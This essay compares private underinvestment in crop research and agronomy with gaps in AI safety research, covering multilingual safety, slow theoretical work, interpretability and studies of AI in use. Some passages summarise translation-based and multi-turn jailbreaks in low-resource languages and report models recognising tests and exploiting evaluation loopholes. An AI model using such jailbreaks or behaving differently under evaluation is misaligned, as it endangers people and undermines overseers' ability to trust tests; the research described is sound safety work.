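AI safety research deals mostly with English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese. Of the papers from 2024, 118 dealt only with English and 35 did not. They also checked the technical reports of 20 widely multilingual models, and only five described any safety work in several languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

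Chinese has an enormous number of speakers, plenty of text and many paying customers, so purchasing power alone does not explain why there is so little research on it. Part of the reason is probably that the review covers published papers, and researchers everywhere write about English to reach an international audience. The imbalance in papers is therefore a poor measure of the imbalance in what labs do.

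A better test is whether low-resource languages get less attention in safety research than in AI research generally. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks published from 2019 to 2026. Low-resource languages were the main subject of nine of the ten capability benchmarks, but of only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. They chose the capability benchmarks partly as examples of method, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, the nine show that researchers can collect good data in these languages, so scarcity of text is a less convincing explanation for the gap in safety testing.

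Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and most languages of sub-Saharan Africa are almost absent from the safety benchmarks. Coverage by native writers is best for Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, and Mustafa and Wu note that institutions had invested specifically in those languages. Political influence had a similar effect on which crops received research. Of the 37 benchmarks in the review, 34 test only text, which leaves out people who use chatbots mainly by voice.

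Counting languages can make coverage look better than it is. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets and judged the Hausa, Swahili and French parts separately. A dataset that advertised many languages could contain, for one of them, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single person. One team had translated and checked Hausa and Swahili text by the same process, and the Swahili easily met its standard for translation quality while part of the Hausa fell below it. None of the 20 datasets had Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content written by native speakers.

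Some researchers have started to fill these gaps with work on single languages or regions, including *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a set of safety tests in Albanian, and *AfriGuard* (2026), on refusing harmful requests in African languages. One lab, Cohere, which sells multilingual models to businesses, has also taken a prominent part. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), which Cohere published, describes a large gap in safety between a handful of dominant languages and many others. It shares three authors with the review of nearly 300 papers. This exception fits the theory, because a lab whose customers pay for many languages has a larger W for this research than its rivals do.

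### Whether safety training in English carries over

Languages differ from crops because a lab trains one model for all of them, whereas a breeder who improves maize does nothing for cassava. If training the model to refuse harmful requests in English also makes it refuse them in Hausa, covering each additional language costs the lab almost nothing, and the size of that language's market hardly matters.

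In 2023, safety training carried over poorly to low-resource languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* cites an experiment in which researchers used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests into such languages and bypassed OpenAI's GPT-4 safeguards 79% of the time. Mustafa and Wu cite another team's finding that models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

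This kind of attack works much less often on newer models. Onuoha and colleagues compare two tests. In the first, a model from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of attacks in Swahili. In the second, a 2026 replication on commercial models, single translated requests mostly failed. Anthropic found minimal differences between languages when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. But all seven languages have tens of millions of speakers and a lot of text.

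The 2026 replication also tested longer conversations, in which the user works toward a harmful request over several messages. Models gave harmful responses in roughly 42% to 71% of these, depending on the model and the language. Such attacks can also succeed in English, so the rates alone do not show that speakers of small languages are worse off. Translation quality was the main factor behind the remaining differences between languages, which suggests some of them come from the tests rather than the models. Onuoha and colleagues think developers fixed the weakness that was easy to measure but not the one that could only be found using carefully reviewed conversations by native speakers. The improvement could equally have come from better general training. If so, the next generation of models may handle long conversations in Hausa about as well as in English without special effort.

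The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when people write in languages other than English, especially low-resource ones, or mix several in one request. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The report draws on a test described by Vij and colleagues (2026). Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, from French to Telugu, and tried them on two models with downloadable weights.

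In that exercise, automatic grades also differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A lab could test hundreds of languages cheaply if a language model could grade the answers. Until automatic grading improves, a lab that wants to know whether its safeguards carry over to another language will have to pay people who speak it. Japanese is the language of a rich country, so a large market does not guarantee that the automatic tools work.

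Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is to fix. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes it to models' actions rather than their internal representations. On this view, a model may internally represent a request in a small language as harmful and answer it anyway, and a lab might be able to correct this without collecting much new data. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), however, cites evidence that training a model in English to be less biased and less toxic helps only partly in other languages, and often makes its writing in them worse. The effect depends on how much text in the language was in the model's initial training data, so the languages with the least text would probably benefit least.

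Some dangers are also local, as pests are. The Taiwanese researchers built their own tests because they think a model needs knowledge of Taiwan to recognize harmful content there, and translated English examples do not supply it. *AlbanianLLMSafety* notes that Chinese safety tests include kinds of misinformation that English ones lack. Better refusals in English are unlikely to help with a fraud that exists only in Lagos, just as a crop's resistance to an American beetle does not protect it from the stalk borer.

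Most multilingual tests measure only whether a model refuses. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that they miss cases in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's analysis of its Claude models found that they were warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and more often questioned assumptions and corrected details in English and Russian. Users may like the warmth, and it need not do harm. But Bengio and colleagues describe warm models that are prone to error, which gives a lab reason to check whether its model is less likely to correct Hindi speakers who have a mistaken belief about a medicine.

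### Misuse that crosses languages

Labs have a reason to make their models safe in small languages that does not apply to seed companies and minor crops. A criminal in Ohio who speaks no Hausa can translate a request for weapon instructions into Hausa, send it to the model and translate the answer back. The victims may live in the lab's home country, where they can sue and newspapers will report the attack. The lab would therefore want to block such requests even if it had no customers in Nigeria. It has much less reason to act when a teenager in Kano writes about suicide in Hausa, because the harm falls on someone who pays nothing and whom its regulators and investors are unlikely to hear about.

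This suggests that labs will neglect small languages selectively. They will probably work to stop people from using those languages to get around safeguards against weapons and hacking, but do less about harms to the speakers themselves. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Developers' models now resist the simple translation trick, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing in many languages concerns weapons and cyberattacks. By contrast, Onuoha and colleagues found nothing by native writers in Hausa or Swahili on some subjects, including self-harm. However, many of the datasets they examined were made by academics and volunteers, so the gap partly reflects what outsiders chose to study. Labs may hold better data that they have not released.

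## Research far from a product

A company with many customers and a strong patent can still turn down research that would take twenty years to pay off. A new crop variety is the result of a long series of research stages. The early stages are the furthest from anything a farmer can buy, and their results help competitors nearly as much as the company that paid for them.

### From the seed collection to the farm

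To breed a wheat that resists a new fungus, researchers first have to learn how plants inherit the resistance and where its genes lie in the DNA. Someone must also have kept seed of old farm varieties and wild grasses, one of which may be resistant, and regrown it from time to time so that it did not die in storage.

The next stage is pre-breeding, which turns wild or unadapted plants into parents that breeders can use. A wild grass may resist the fungus but also drop its grain on the ground. Pre-breeders cross it with wheat, then repeatedly cross the offspring with wheat until they have a plant that keeps the grass's resistance but few of its other traits. A commercial breeder can then cross this plant with the best current varieties, select among the offspring for several seasons and enter the best one in official trials.

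Even the last stage of crop research, developing a variety, usually takes British breeders six to 15 years, and sometimes 20, according to Barnes, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) in *The UK Plant Breeding Sector and Innovation*. A successful wheat or barley variety then has a commercial life of only five or six years.

In the funding model, a delay can turn a profitable project into a loss. The $10 million project in the earlier example brought the firm $30 million immediately. If the result takes 15 years and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year, that $30 million is worth $7.2 million today, and the firm loses $2.8 million. If the result takes 25 years, the firm loses money even if it collects the result's full $100 million value. A society that discounts at 3% would still gain about $38 million from that 25-year project.

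The share the firm collects, s, is also smaller for research nearer the start of the chain. Farmers pay for the seed of a finished variety, but British plant variety rights, like the American act of 1970, let rivals use a protected variety in their own crosses. Once one company sells a wheat with the grass's resistance, the others can breed it into theirs. The genetics is useful to even more people, since a published finding about wheat may help breeders of barley or rye. Nobody can predict which sample in a seed collection will matter, when, or to whom.

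Lindner (2003), in *Access Issues for Plant Breeders in an Increasingly Privatized World*, argues that a market in these early inputs would work badly even if a company could charge for them. Any number of breeders can use the same collection or breeding method without using it up, so it would be wasteful for each company to build its own. If a single company owned it and charged for access, some breeders would go without it even though sharing it would cost nothing, and the owner would still produce too little of it. Lindner expects that if public money falls and nothing replaces it, progress in breeding methods will eventually stall and private breeding will become less profitable. The argument is theoretical, and Lindner applies it to Australia, where companies were only beginning to take over wheat breeding.

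Payments for the use of seed collections have been tiny. An international treaty lets breeders obtain material from a shared system of collections, and some of the profits from varieties bred with it should go into a fund for conservation and small farmers. Only six seed companies had paid anything by the time of negotiations in Lima in November 2025, according to Devex's *Can nations hammer out a deal to preserve crop diversity*. Their payments totaled $824,680, or 2.2% of the fund's income, and the rest was mainly voluntary contributions. The total is low partly because it takes a long time to turn a seed sample into a commercial variety. IISD's *No consensus on measures to enhance ITPGRFA's Multilateral System* describes governments' efforts since 2013 to raise payments from users. IISD's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025) reports that they left Lima without an agreement.

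Congress provides most of the funding for the US national seed collection, although USDA's *National Plant Germplasm System* describes private companies as major users. In the late 1990s the collection held 440,000 samples of 85 crops on a budget of $23.3 million, or about $53 a sample, and Traxler thought it dangerously underfunded. Public funding has its own risks. Siddiqi, a reporter for Ohio News Connection, reports that budget cuts and mass firings under the Trump administration disrupted the collection. A court reinstated some of the fired scientists, but many had not returned, which put that year's regrowing of seed at risk.

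### Which stages companies worked on in 1994

In Kenneth Frey's 1994 survey of plant breeders, 79% of those in private companies worked on developing finished varieties, 11% on genetic enhancement (roughly what others call pre-breeding) and 10% on basic research on plant breeding. The table, from Traxler, shows the share of all breeders at each of these stages of research who worked for companies.

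| Stage | All crops | Hybrid cereals | Soybeans | Pure-line cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished varieties | 83% | 98% | 79% | 67% |
| Genetic enhancement | 41% | 62% | 41% | 31% |
| Basic plant breeding research | 38% | 74% | 34% | 11% |
| All stages | 68% | 91% | 65% | 48% |

These percentages imply that public breeders were spread much more evenly, with about a third at each stage. Public institutions had far fewer breeders overall but employed the majority at each of the two early stages.

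Companies' share of the work fell most sharply with distance from the product in crops where they could charge least. In hybrid cereals, their share fell from 98% for finished varieties to 74% for basic research, while in pure-line cereals such as wheat it fell from 67% to 11%. Companies had about 64 breeders doing basic research on hybrid cereals and about six on all pure-line cereals combined.

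Companies divided their staff similarly for hybrid and non-hybrid cereals, with 82% working on finished varieties in both cases. So they did a larger share of the early research on hybrids mostly because they had far more breeders in total working on those crops. A company that can charge for seed seems to do more research of every kind, including some that is years from a sale.

The survey describes a division of labor, but it can't show that anyone did too little early research. Public breeders may have moved to the early stages because companies had taken over the later ones. This happened in maize, where public varieties disappeared in the 1940s and public parent lines in the 1970s. Companies may also have done less early research because public institutions gave them the results for free. *Examination of Plant Breeding at U.S. Academic Institutions and Private Companies* (Sylak-Glassman,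 Clavin and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 follow-up, but only 14 of 22 companies replied, so it can't establish how the private side has changed since. It did find fewer public breeders developing maize and soybean varieties, which some interviewees attributed to private competition.

### Early research that buys a lead

The survey covered traditional seed companies but missed the chemical and biotechnology firms, such as Monsanto and DuPont, that were then buying seed companies. Traxler points out that these firms were spending huge sums on work such as mapping genomes, which would have counted as exotic basic science in 1990. Traxler thought that most basic plant research had become private by 1999, but acknowledged that data were scarce.

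Traxler suggests that the firms were paying for a head start. An older study of patents in other industries had found that a patent might hold off competitors for as little as two or three years, but Traxler argues that even a two-year lead could be worth a lot in a seed market that was changing so fast. The firm only needs to keep the knowledge to itself until it has put a product on the market.

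Traxler offers this explanation as a conjecture and does not test it. The explanation also covers only some early research. A firm that maps a genome can use the map at once to find genes for its own varieties, but keeping 10,000 samples of wild wheat alive gives it no lead over its rivals. If the explanation is right, companies will fund basic work when they can turn it into a product before their rivals do, and will not fund the rest.

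### The sale of the Plant Breeding Institute

When Britain sold the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge in 1987, it separated the institute's molecular biologists from its plant breeders. In 1985, the institute's varieties had accounted for 92% of the winter wheat seed sold in the country.

Thirtle, Bottomley and colleagues (1998), in *The rise and fall of public sector plant breeding*, measured how long public plant-breeding research took to reach farmers. They used three linked equations. The first related spending at the John Innes Institute, a public center for basic plant science, to the number of papers it published. The second related those papers, and the Plant Breeding Institute's own spending, to the yields of new wheat varieties in trial plots. The third related trial yields to farm yields, allowing for fertilizer and private technology.

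The institute's spending had no measurable effect on trial yields for nine years. The effect peaked after 11 years, and the effect on farm yields peaked about four years later, 15 years after the spending. Basic research at John Innes took 18 to 19 years to have its greatest effect on farms. The return to society on the institute's spending was between 14% and 25% a year, even when Thirtle and colleagues charged its entire budget to wheat and barley. They put the return on basic research at 17% or more, and think the true figure was higher because other institutes also used the results.

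These estimates come from one unusually successful institute, and they rely on correlations between series that all rose over the same decades, which can be coincidental. Thirtle and colleagues tested for such coincidences and found stable relationships, but the full set of equations covers only 1953 to 1987.

At a discount rate of 10%, waiting three or four more years for a result reduces its value to a firm by between a quarter and a third. That reduction is too small to explain why companies employed 83% of American breeders working on finished varieties but only 38% of those doing basic research. Most of the difference probably comes from spillovers, or from public institutions already doing the work.

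By the time of the sale, breeding finished varieties at the institute paid for itself. Britain had introduced plant variety rights in 1964, and by 1986 the institute's varieties earned £5.76 million a year after marketing costs, while breeding them cost £2.8 million. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that one major advantage of combining breeding and marketing would be that money from seed sales could go directly into more breeding. Unilever, the consumer goods company, outbid two rivals for the institute and the agency that marketed its seed. Stewart's *Sale of Lab To Unilever Endorsed* reports that several senior scientists had already left because they feared the new owner would replace basic research with short-term projects. Later, when Monsanto owned the institute, the British think tank ODI used the sale as an example of how governments might privatize programs that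 produce few public goods.

The government kept much of the institute's basic science in the public sector. Some of the institute's scientists became the Cambridge Laboratory, which later moved to Norwich and joined the same organization as John Innes. The private company hired 25 biotechnologists to replace them. Public research then received unplanned funding. The Charity Commission ruled that the institute had legally been a charitable trust, so the government had to return £38.85 million of the £66 million price to the institute's governing body, which spent the money on a new laboratory and 25 more scientists.

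Thirtle and colleagues conclude that the institute's past success is not a strong argument against selling it, since breeding had become profitable and private companies were recovering. But they published in 1998, too early to judge the sale's effects. They estimate that breeding takes about 11 years to show up in trial plots, so work begun just after the sale would have appeared around that year. The institute's varieties still made up about 64% of wheat seed for the 1995 crop, but breeders had probably started most of them under public ownership.

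Later evidence is less favorable. Galushko and Gray (2014), in *Twenty five years of private wheat breeding in the UK*, interviewed sixteen experts who worked in British wheat research and breeding. The system looked healthy by then, but the transition had not been smooth. Britain had only recently found policies and funding that let public scientists at the early stages of research work with private breeders. An earlier version of the study, *Privatization of Crop Breeding in the UK* (Galushko and Gray, 2013), dates the interviews to July 2012 and describes the private wheat industry as small and arguably underfunded. Sixteen interviews can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in budgets, but they can't measure how much yield was lost as a result. People who still worked in the field may also remember the past differently from those who left it.

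The dates of later programs support their account. In 2003, sixteen years after the sale, the government began funding a network to supply British companies with pre-bred wheat with new traits, according to Rothamsted Research's *Wheat Genetic Improvement Network*. The government still funds it, according to GWCT's *The Wheat Genetic Improvement Network meeting*. The sale had left too few people doing the work between public scientists' research and private breeding.

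Companies now depend heavily on the public half. Barnes and colleagues estimate that all the agricultural and vegetable breeders in Britain together spend £30 million to £40 million a year on research, and find that most of them rely on public facilities and expertise. Britain's main public funder of biology spent £221.7 million on wheat alone between 2010 and 2022, or about £18 million a year, according to Warwick Economics & Development's *Evaluation of the socio-economic impacts arising from BBSRC's investment in wheat research* (2023). One commercial breeder told the evaluators that 90% of the genetic markers it used came from this research. (A marker is a recognizable stretch of DNA that shows whether a seedling carries a wanted gene.)

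The evaluators expect the benefits to take closer to 20 or 25 years than 10 to arrive, and forecast a return of £4 for every £1 spent. This figure is weaker evidence than the returns Thirtle and colleagues calculated from past harvests, because the funder commissioned the study and most of the benefits are still to come.

### Theory, safety by design and new training methods

Three areas of safety research resemble the early stages of breeding. Researchers in the theory of agency and learning study questions such as when a system that pursues a goal will let people correct it, and why training on examples produces one general rule rather than another. Researchers in safety by design try to build systems with a mathematical proof that they will not do certain things, or at least a calculated limit on the risk that they will. Others look for alternatives to current training methods, such as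 ways to train systems that predict and explain but do not act.

Theorems about correctable agents, proofs of safety and new training methods are all likely to have a long t and a low s. A theorem about correctable agents may take years to affect any product, and a rival can use it as soon as it is published. A proof of safety needs a precise description of both the harm and the part of the world where it might happen, which nobody yet has for a general-purpose assistant. New training methods are also hard to adopt commercially because labs have built their software, staff and data centers around the present ones. A lab would switch to get a more capable model, but it has much less reason to switch for one that is safer but no more useful.

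Donors and governments have paid for much of this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, used donors' money to study the theory of agency for more than a decade. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a program on mathematically guaranteed safety. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit working on AI that does not act on its own, with about $30 million from donors.

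Labs also do some theory. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. Nobody publishes a count of safety researchers by research stage and employer, as Frey did for plant breeders, so we can't tell from these examples what share of the work labs pay for.

Private investors will sometimes wait a long time for a result they expect to own. The company Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025, although it plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe system more intelligent than people. It publishes almost nothing about its methods and, like the companies that did basic research on hybrid maize, hopes to keep what it finds. These cases suggest that spillovers deter private investors more than delay does.

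The British case also suggests that funding theory outside the labs may not be enough. Before a lab can use a theorem, someone has to do the equivalent of pre-breeding, which means turning the theorem into a training method, trying it on a small model, finding out why it fails and trying it on a larger one. A university can do the first steps, but only a lab can test the method on its most capable model. If nobody pays for the steps in between, good theory may be published without changing how labs train their models.

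### Why labs pay for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model by examining its internal calculations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all had teams working on this, although the crop evidence would suggest that labs neglect it, because it began as basic science with no obvious product. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and found that its model chose a rhyming word before writing the line of verse that ended with it.

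One possible reason is to gain a commercial lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that the company would try to use the research to gain an advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Investors also see a market. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million that month, partly from Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. But Anthropic has published many of its methods and gave away its tracing tools in May 2025. A company that mainly wanted a lead over its rivals would be unlikely to do that.

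Interpretability may also be closer to the product than it appears. A lab that can find the internal cause of a fault can fix the model it sells, and it needs no one else's permission to study that model's internals. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, then suppressed them to see whether the model behaved worse. Work like this can be useful within a single product cycle.

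Google DeepMind's choices fit this explanation. In March 2025 its researchers reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal activity into recognizable features, did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. They gave the method lower priority, and later that year the team said it would judge its work more by progress on practical tasks. One counterexample is the research OpenAI published in November 2025 on models with most of their internal connections removed, which are easier to understand but far too inefficient to sell.

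Conviction and recruitment probably matter as well. Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic, had worked on interpretability for years before the company existed, and Amodei's essay argues for it mainly on safety grounds. Scientists who want to publish may prefer a lab that lets them. These motives would explain why Anthropic gives tools away, but they don't settle why it chose interpretability over the theory of agency, which some people consider just as important for safety.

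The best explanation is probably that a lab can apply interpretability research to a model it already owns. The lab has the model's weights, can test a finding the same week, and benefits even if rivals learn the method. A general theorem has none of these advantages. Labs should therefore be more willing to fund early research that they can use on their own models, and their interpretability work may shift toward finding faults in current products, leaving others to do the slower work of trying to fully understand models.

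### Short timelines and slow research

Many people in AI expect AI systems to surpass human experts within a few years. If they are right, research that takes 15 years may come too late to help, and society as well as the labs would have reason to fund less of it.

The funding model can include this risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI changes so much that the result no longer matters. The chance that a result is still useful is then about 21% after 15 years, compared with 73% after three. In the earlier example, society's gain from the 15-year project falls from $54 million to about $3 million, and a 20-year project is no longer worth doing, so a lab that turned it down would not be underfunding it.

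However, assuming a constant yearly risk may exaggerate the loss. If the change is equally likely to come within five years or after more than thirty, the 15-year project keeps half its value. The delay may also shrink. Warwick Economics & Development reports that one British institute cut the time to identify a wheat gene from three to six years to less than a month. AI systems that prove theorems could speed up theoretical work in the same way, if someone has stated the problem well enough for them to start.

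It is also hard to predict when a result will be useful. The Plant Breeding Institute released high-yielding barleys from 1933, but brewers disliked them and farmers ignored them. After the war, meat prices rose much faster than barley prices, farmers began feeding barley to livestock, and by 1960 the institute's barleys covered 69% of the barley acreage. Similarly, a theory of correctable agents that no lab wants today could become valuable if a serious accident made present methods unacceptable.

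Funders that have nothing to sell can help show whether labs neglect slow research because of short timelines or for commercial reasons. If short timelines make slow research not worth doing, these funders should abandon it too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did so in 2024, moving its main effort to policy and public communication because its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. But LawZero started a year later, and the British program on guaranteed safety began in the same period. Some funders without a product evidently still think slow research is worth paying for, so short timelines are unlikely to be the only reason that labs do little of it.

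## Research on how a product is used, from agronomy to interacting AI systems

Companies also neglect some research that is quick, cheap and practical. An agronomist can often learn in a few seasons whether wheat does better after a crop of peas, and farmers can use the answer the following spring. Seed and chemical companies do little of this work because it gives them nothing to sell.

### Advice that a neighbor can copy

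Suppose a company spends $1 million on field trials and finds that growing peas before wheat lets farmers use a third less fertilizer. It can charge the first farmer for this advice, but the neighbors can see the peas and plant their own. The advice may be worth $50 million to farmers (W), while the company collects almost none of it (s is close to zero). Clancy and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to put into a patentable product or service. Some of it also requires farmers to act together. A campaign to eradicate a pest, for example, can fail if a few farms in the district don't take part.

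*The Future Governance of Crop Research in Western Canada* (Gray, 2015) classes agronomy, crop disease research, and seed and chemical testing as industry goods, which serve one industry but can't be withheld from individual growers. Protected varieties, pesticides and patented machines are private goods, which a firm can charge for.

In pest control, a company can raise predatory insects and sell them by the box, but it earns nothing when a farmer leaves a grassy bank beside the wheat for wild beetles to live in. *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering* (Vanloqueren and Baret, 2009) describes a similar contrast between genetic engineering, which changes one part of the farm, and agroecology, which changes how the parts work together. A company can sell seed for an engineered plant, but it can't package a crop rotation for sale.

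Research that companies can't sell may still be very valuable. On the Canadian Prairies, many farmers stopped plowing and began sowing straight into the stubble of the last crop, a practice called zero tillage. *Producer Engagement in Research Funding* (Gray, 2017) estimates the benefits from 1985 to 2012 at 18.7 billion Canadian dollars. About half came from lower costs and from cropping land that farmers used to leave bare, and most of the rest came from better soil. People outside the farms gained $764 million from lower greenhouse gas emissions. If a company had collected 1% of the farmers' gains, it would have received about $180 million.

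Gray's 2015 figures imply that each dollar spent on zero-tillage research returned $52, compared with $36 for grower-funded wheat breeding. In the 2017 figures, the return on wheat breeding is lower, at about $20. These returns suggest that agronomy is at least as good an investment as breeding, but economists chose to study zero tillage after it had succeeded. Cheaper weedkillers and better seeding machines also helped it spread, so research may account for only part of the benefit.

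A company has reason to pay for agronomy that helps sell its product. Farmers who don't plow usually spray more weedkiller, so a weedkiller manufacturer gains from research that makes zero tillage work. It has no such reason to study a crop rotation that suppresses weeds without spraying.

### Who pays for agronomic research

Statistics on private research usually sort spending by product, so they don't show the private share of agronomy research. Benbrook's *Private Sector Research Activities and Prospects* reports that American companies spent an estimated $1.54 billion on research into farm inputs in 1984, including $695 million on pesticides, $290 million on machinery, $152 million on biotechnology and $115 million on plant breeding. No category covers crop rotation, tillage or timing.

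Research on plant nutrients received only $36 million, or 2.3%, although fertilizer made up 20% to 30% of farmers' spending on inputs. Rival companies sell much the same fertilizers, so a company that found a better way to apply them would help its competitors too. Like wheat, fertilizer had a large market but attracted little private research.

Later accounts describe the same division of work. MSSOY's *Status of Public Funding of Agricultural Research* reports that soybean companies do relatively little agronomic research except to test their own new varieties and crop protection products. MSSOY is a soybean growers' site, and it has an interest here because growers' groups pay for much of the remaining work. *The Complementary Roles of the Public and Private Sectors* (King, Toole and Fuglie, 2012) finds that companies developing new farm chemicals spend most of their research money on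 regulatory testing, registration and marketing. Public scientists study pest biology, how pests become resistant, and integrated pest management, which combines several control methods to reduce spraying.

In western Canada, growers and governments pay for much of the agronomic research. A study for the Western Grains Research Foundation counted the equivalent of 83 full-time scientists doing this research in universities and government (Western Grains Research Foundation, *Funding Agronomic Research a Priority for WGRF*). The foundation, which farmers fund, spent just over $10 million on research in 2025, with $2.3 million going to developing varieties and much of the rest to agronomy (Food Industry Network, *Agriculture Canada cuts fire up need for crop breeding pivot*). The federal government gave the foundation over $4 million for agronomy in 2023 (Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, *Minister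 MacAulay announces investment for Western Grains Research Foundation*, 2023).

A crop can have a large private breeding industry and still rely on growers to fund agronomy research. Canola, an oilseed that companies sell as hybrids, is an example. In 2010, according to Gray, private breeding of Canadian canola cost 1.30% of the crop's value, while research funded by growers' levies cost 0.04%.

Public funders also favor breeding. ACIL Allen's *International benchmarking study* (2023) compares public grain research over about five years and finds that Australia spent 44% on genetics, 24% on crop protection and 12% on agronomy and farming systems. The United States spent more than half on genetics. Public money therefore does not automatically go where companies spend least, though these shares do not show how much spending on agronomy would be best. Vanloqueren and Baret attribute the neglect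 of agroecology partly to scientists' habits of thought and governments' funding priorities, so commercial incentives are only part of the explanation.

### Charging for farm advice in England and Wales

The Agricultural Development and Advisory Service (ADAS) gave farmers in England and Wales free advice until the late 1980s, when the government made it charge for much of its work. The government sold it in 1997.

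A member of the House of Lords said in a debate (Hansard, 1996) that charging for advice had reduced how much individual farmers received, particularly smaller ones. The speaker, a private farm consultant, explained that one client paying £5,000 was more profitable than ten paying £500 each, because every client takes time to visit and understand, however small the farm.

Charging for advice did not immediately deter farmers from buying it. Estates Gazette describes a survey of 400 farmers and growers in which the share who bought no advice from anyone fell by 26% between 1986–87 and 1987–88. The survey covers too short a period to show what happened to small farms later. Hansard (1998) records a member of Parliament asking the government to evaluate how privatization had affected advice to farmers. The minister declined and said he understood that ADAS still provided the same services.

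Labarthe and Laurent (2013), in *Privatization of agricultural extension services in the EU*, conclude that privatization unexpectedly harmed small farms. Breaking up the bodies that coordinated advice also made small farms less visible as a group that needed help. But Knierim and Ingram (2024), in *AKIS in England*, find that farmers in many parts of England can choose among many advisers. Both findings can be true if this choice mainly benefits farmers who can afford advice.

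Who pays also depends on the kind of advice. British farmers pay for agronomic and business advice, while government subsidizes or fully funds advice on the environment, according to *Country Report UK*. An adviser can charge for telling a farmer what to do in a particular field, because a neighbor with a different field can't simply copy the advice. Advice on keeping fertilizer out of a river mostly helps people downstream, so the farmer has less reason to pay for it. *(Un)willingness to contribute financially towards advice surrounding diffuse water pollution* (Chivers, 2022) examines farmers' reluctance to pay for such advice, which the government provides free.

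Companies also give advice to sell something else. In North America and western Europe, specialists at private firms, especially seed and chemical suppliers, now provide much of farmers' technical support, according to Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST*. These advisers know their products well but have little reason to study how farmers could manage without those products.

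### How people use AI after its release

The equivalent of agronomy in AI is research on how people should use a model. A hospital needs to know which parts of an AI-written summary of a patient's notes a nurse should check. A school needs to know when a chatbot helps children learn and when it does their work for them. Much of this knowledge applies to any lab's model, and a hospital or school can pass it on for free.

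Labs will probably monitor their own products, since they can use what they learn to fix faults and keep customers. They have less reason to share records of incidents. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose because of how a hospital's software passes numbers to it, a public report could help other hospitals and rival labs avoid the same mistake. The lab that reports it would get little of that benefit and might be sued.

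General guidance on using AI most resembles the advice about peas and wheat. A lab may still pay for such guidance if it expects to gain customers. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a $23 million academy with the American Federation of Teachers to train teachers to use AI. The companies gain much more from teachers who use AI confidently than from careful studies of which lessons go better without it, so such studies are likely to depend on other funders.

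Research on use is becoming more important because pre-release tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected. They also note that evidence of real-world harm emerges slowly. If labs and governments can't rely on tests to find a fault before release, they need a quick way to notice it afterwards.

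### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much research deals with AI in use. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI. They studied five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

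They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety," "bias" and "evaluation," which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. From the title and abstract, a model assigned each paper to one of eight topics:

- testing and evaluation
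- alignment
- risks after release, including addictive or manipulative products
- ethics and bias
- agents and groups of agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

To avoid counting joint papers twice, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Companies increasingly focused their safety research on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. The companies consistently gave low priority to policy and to risks after release.

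A separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers looked for particular uses and dangers. The table shows the number of papers after dividing credit for joint work.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on users, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
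| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

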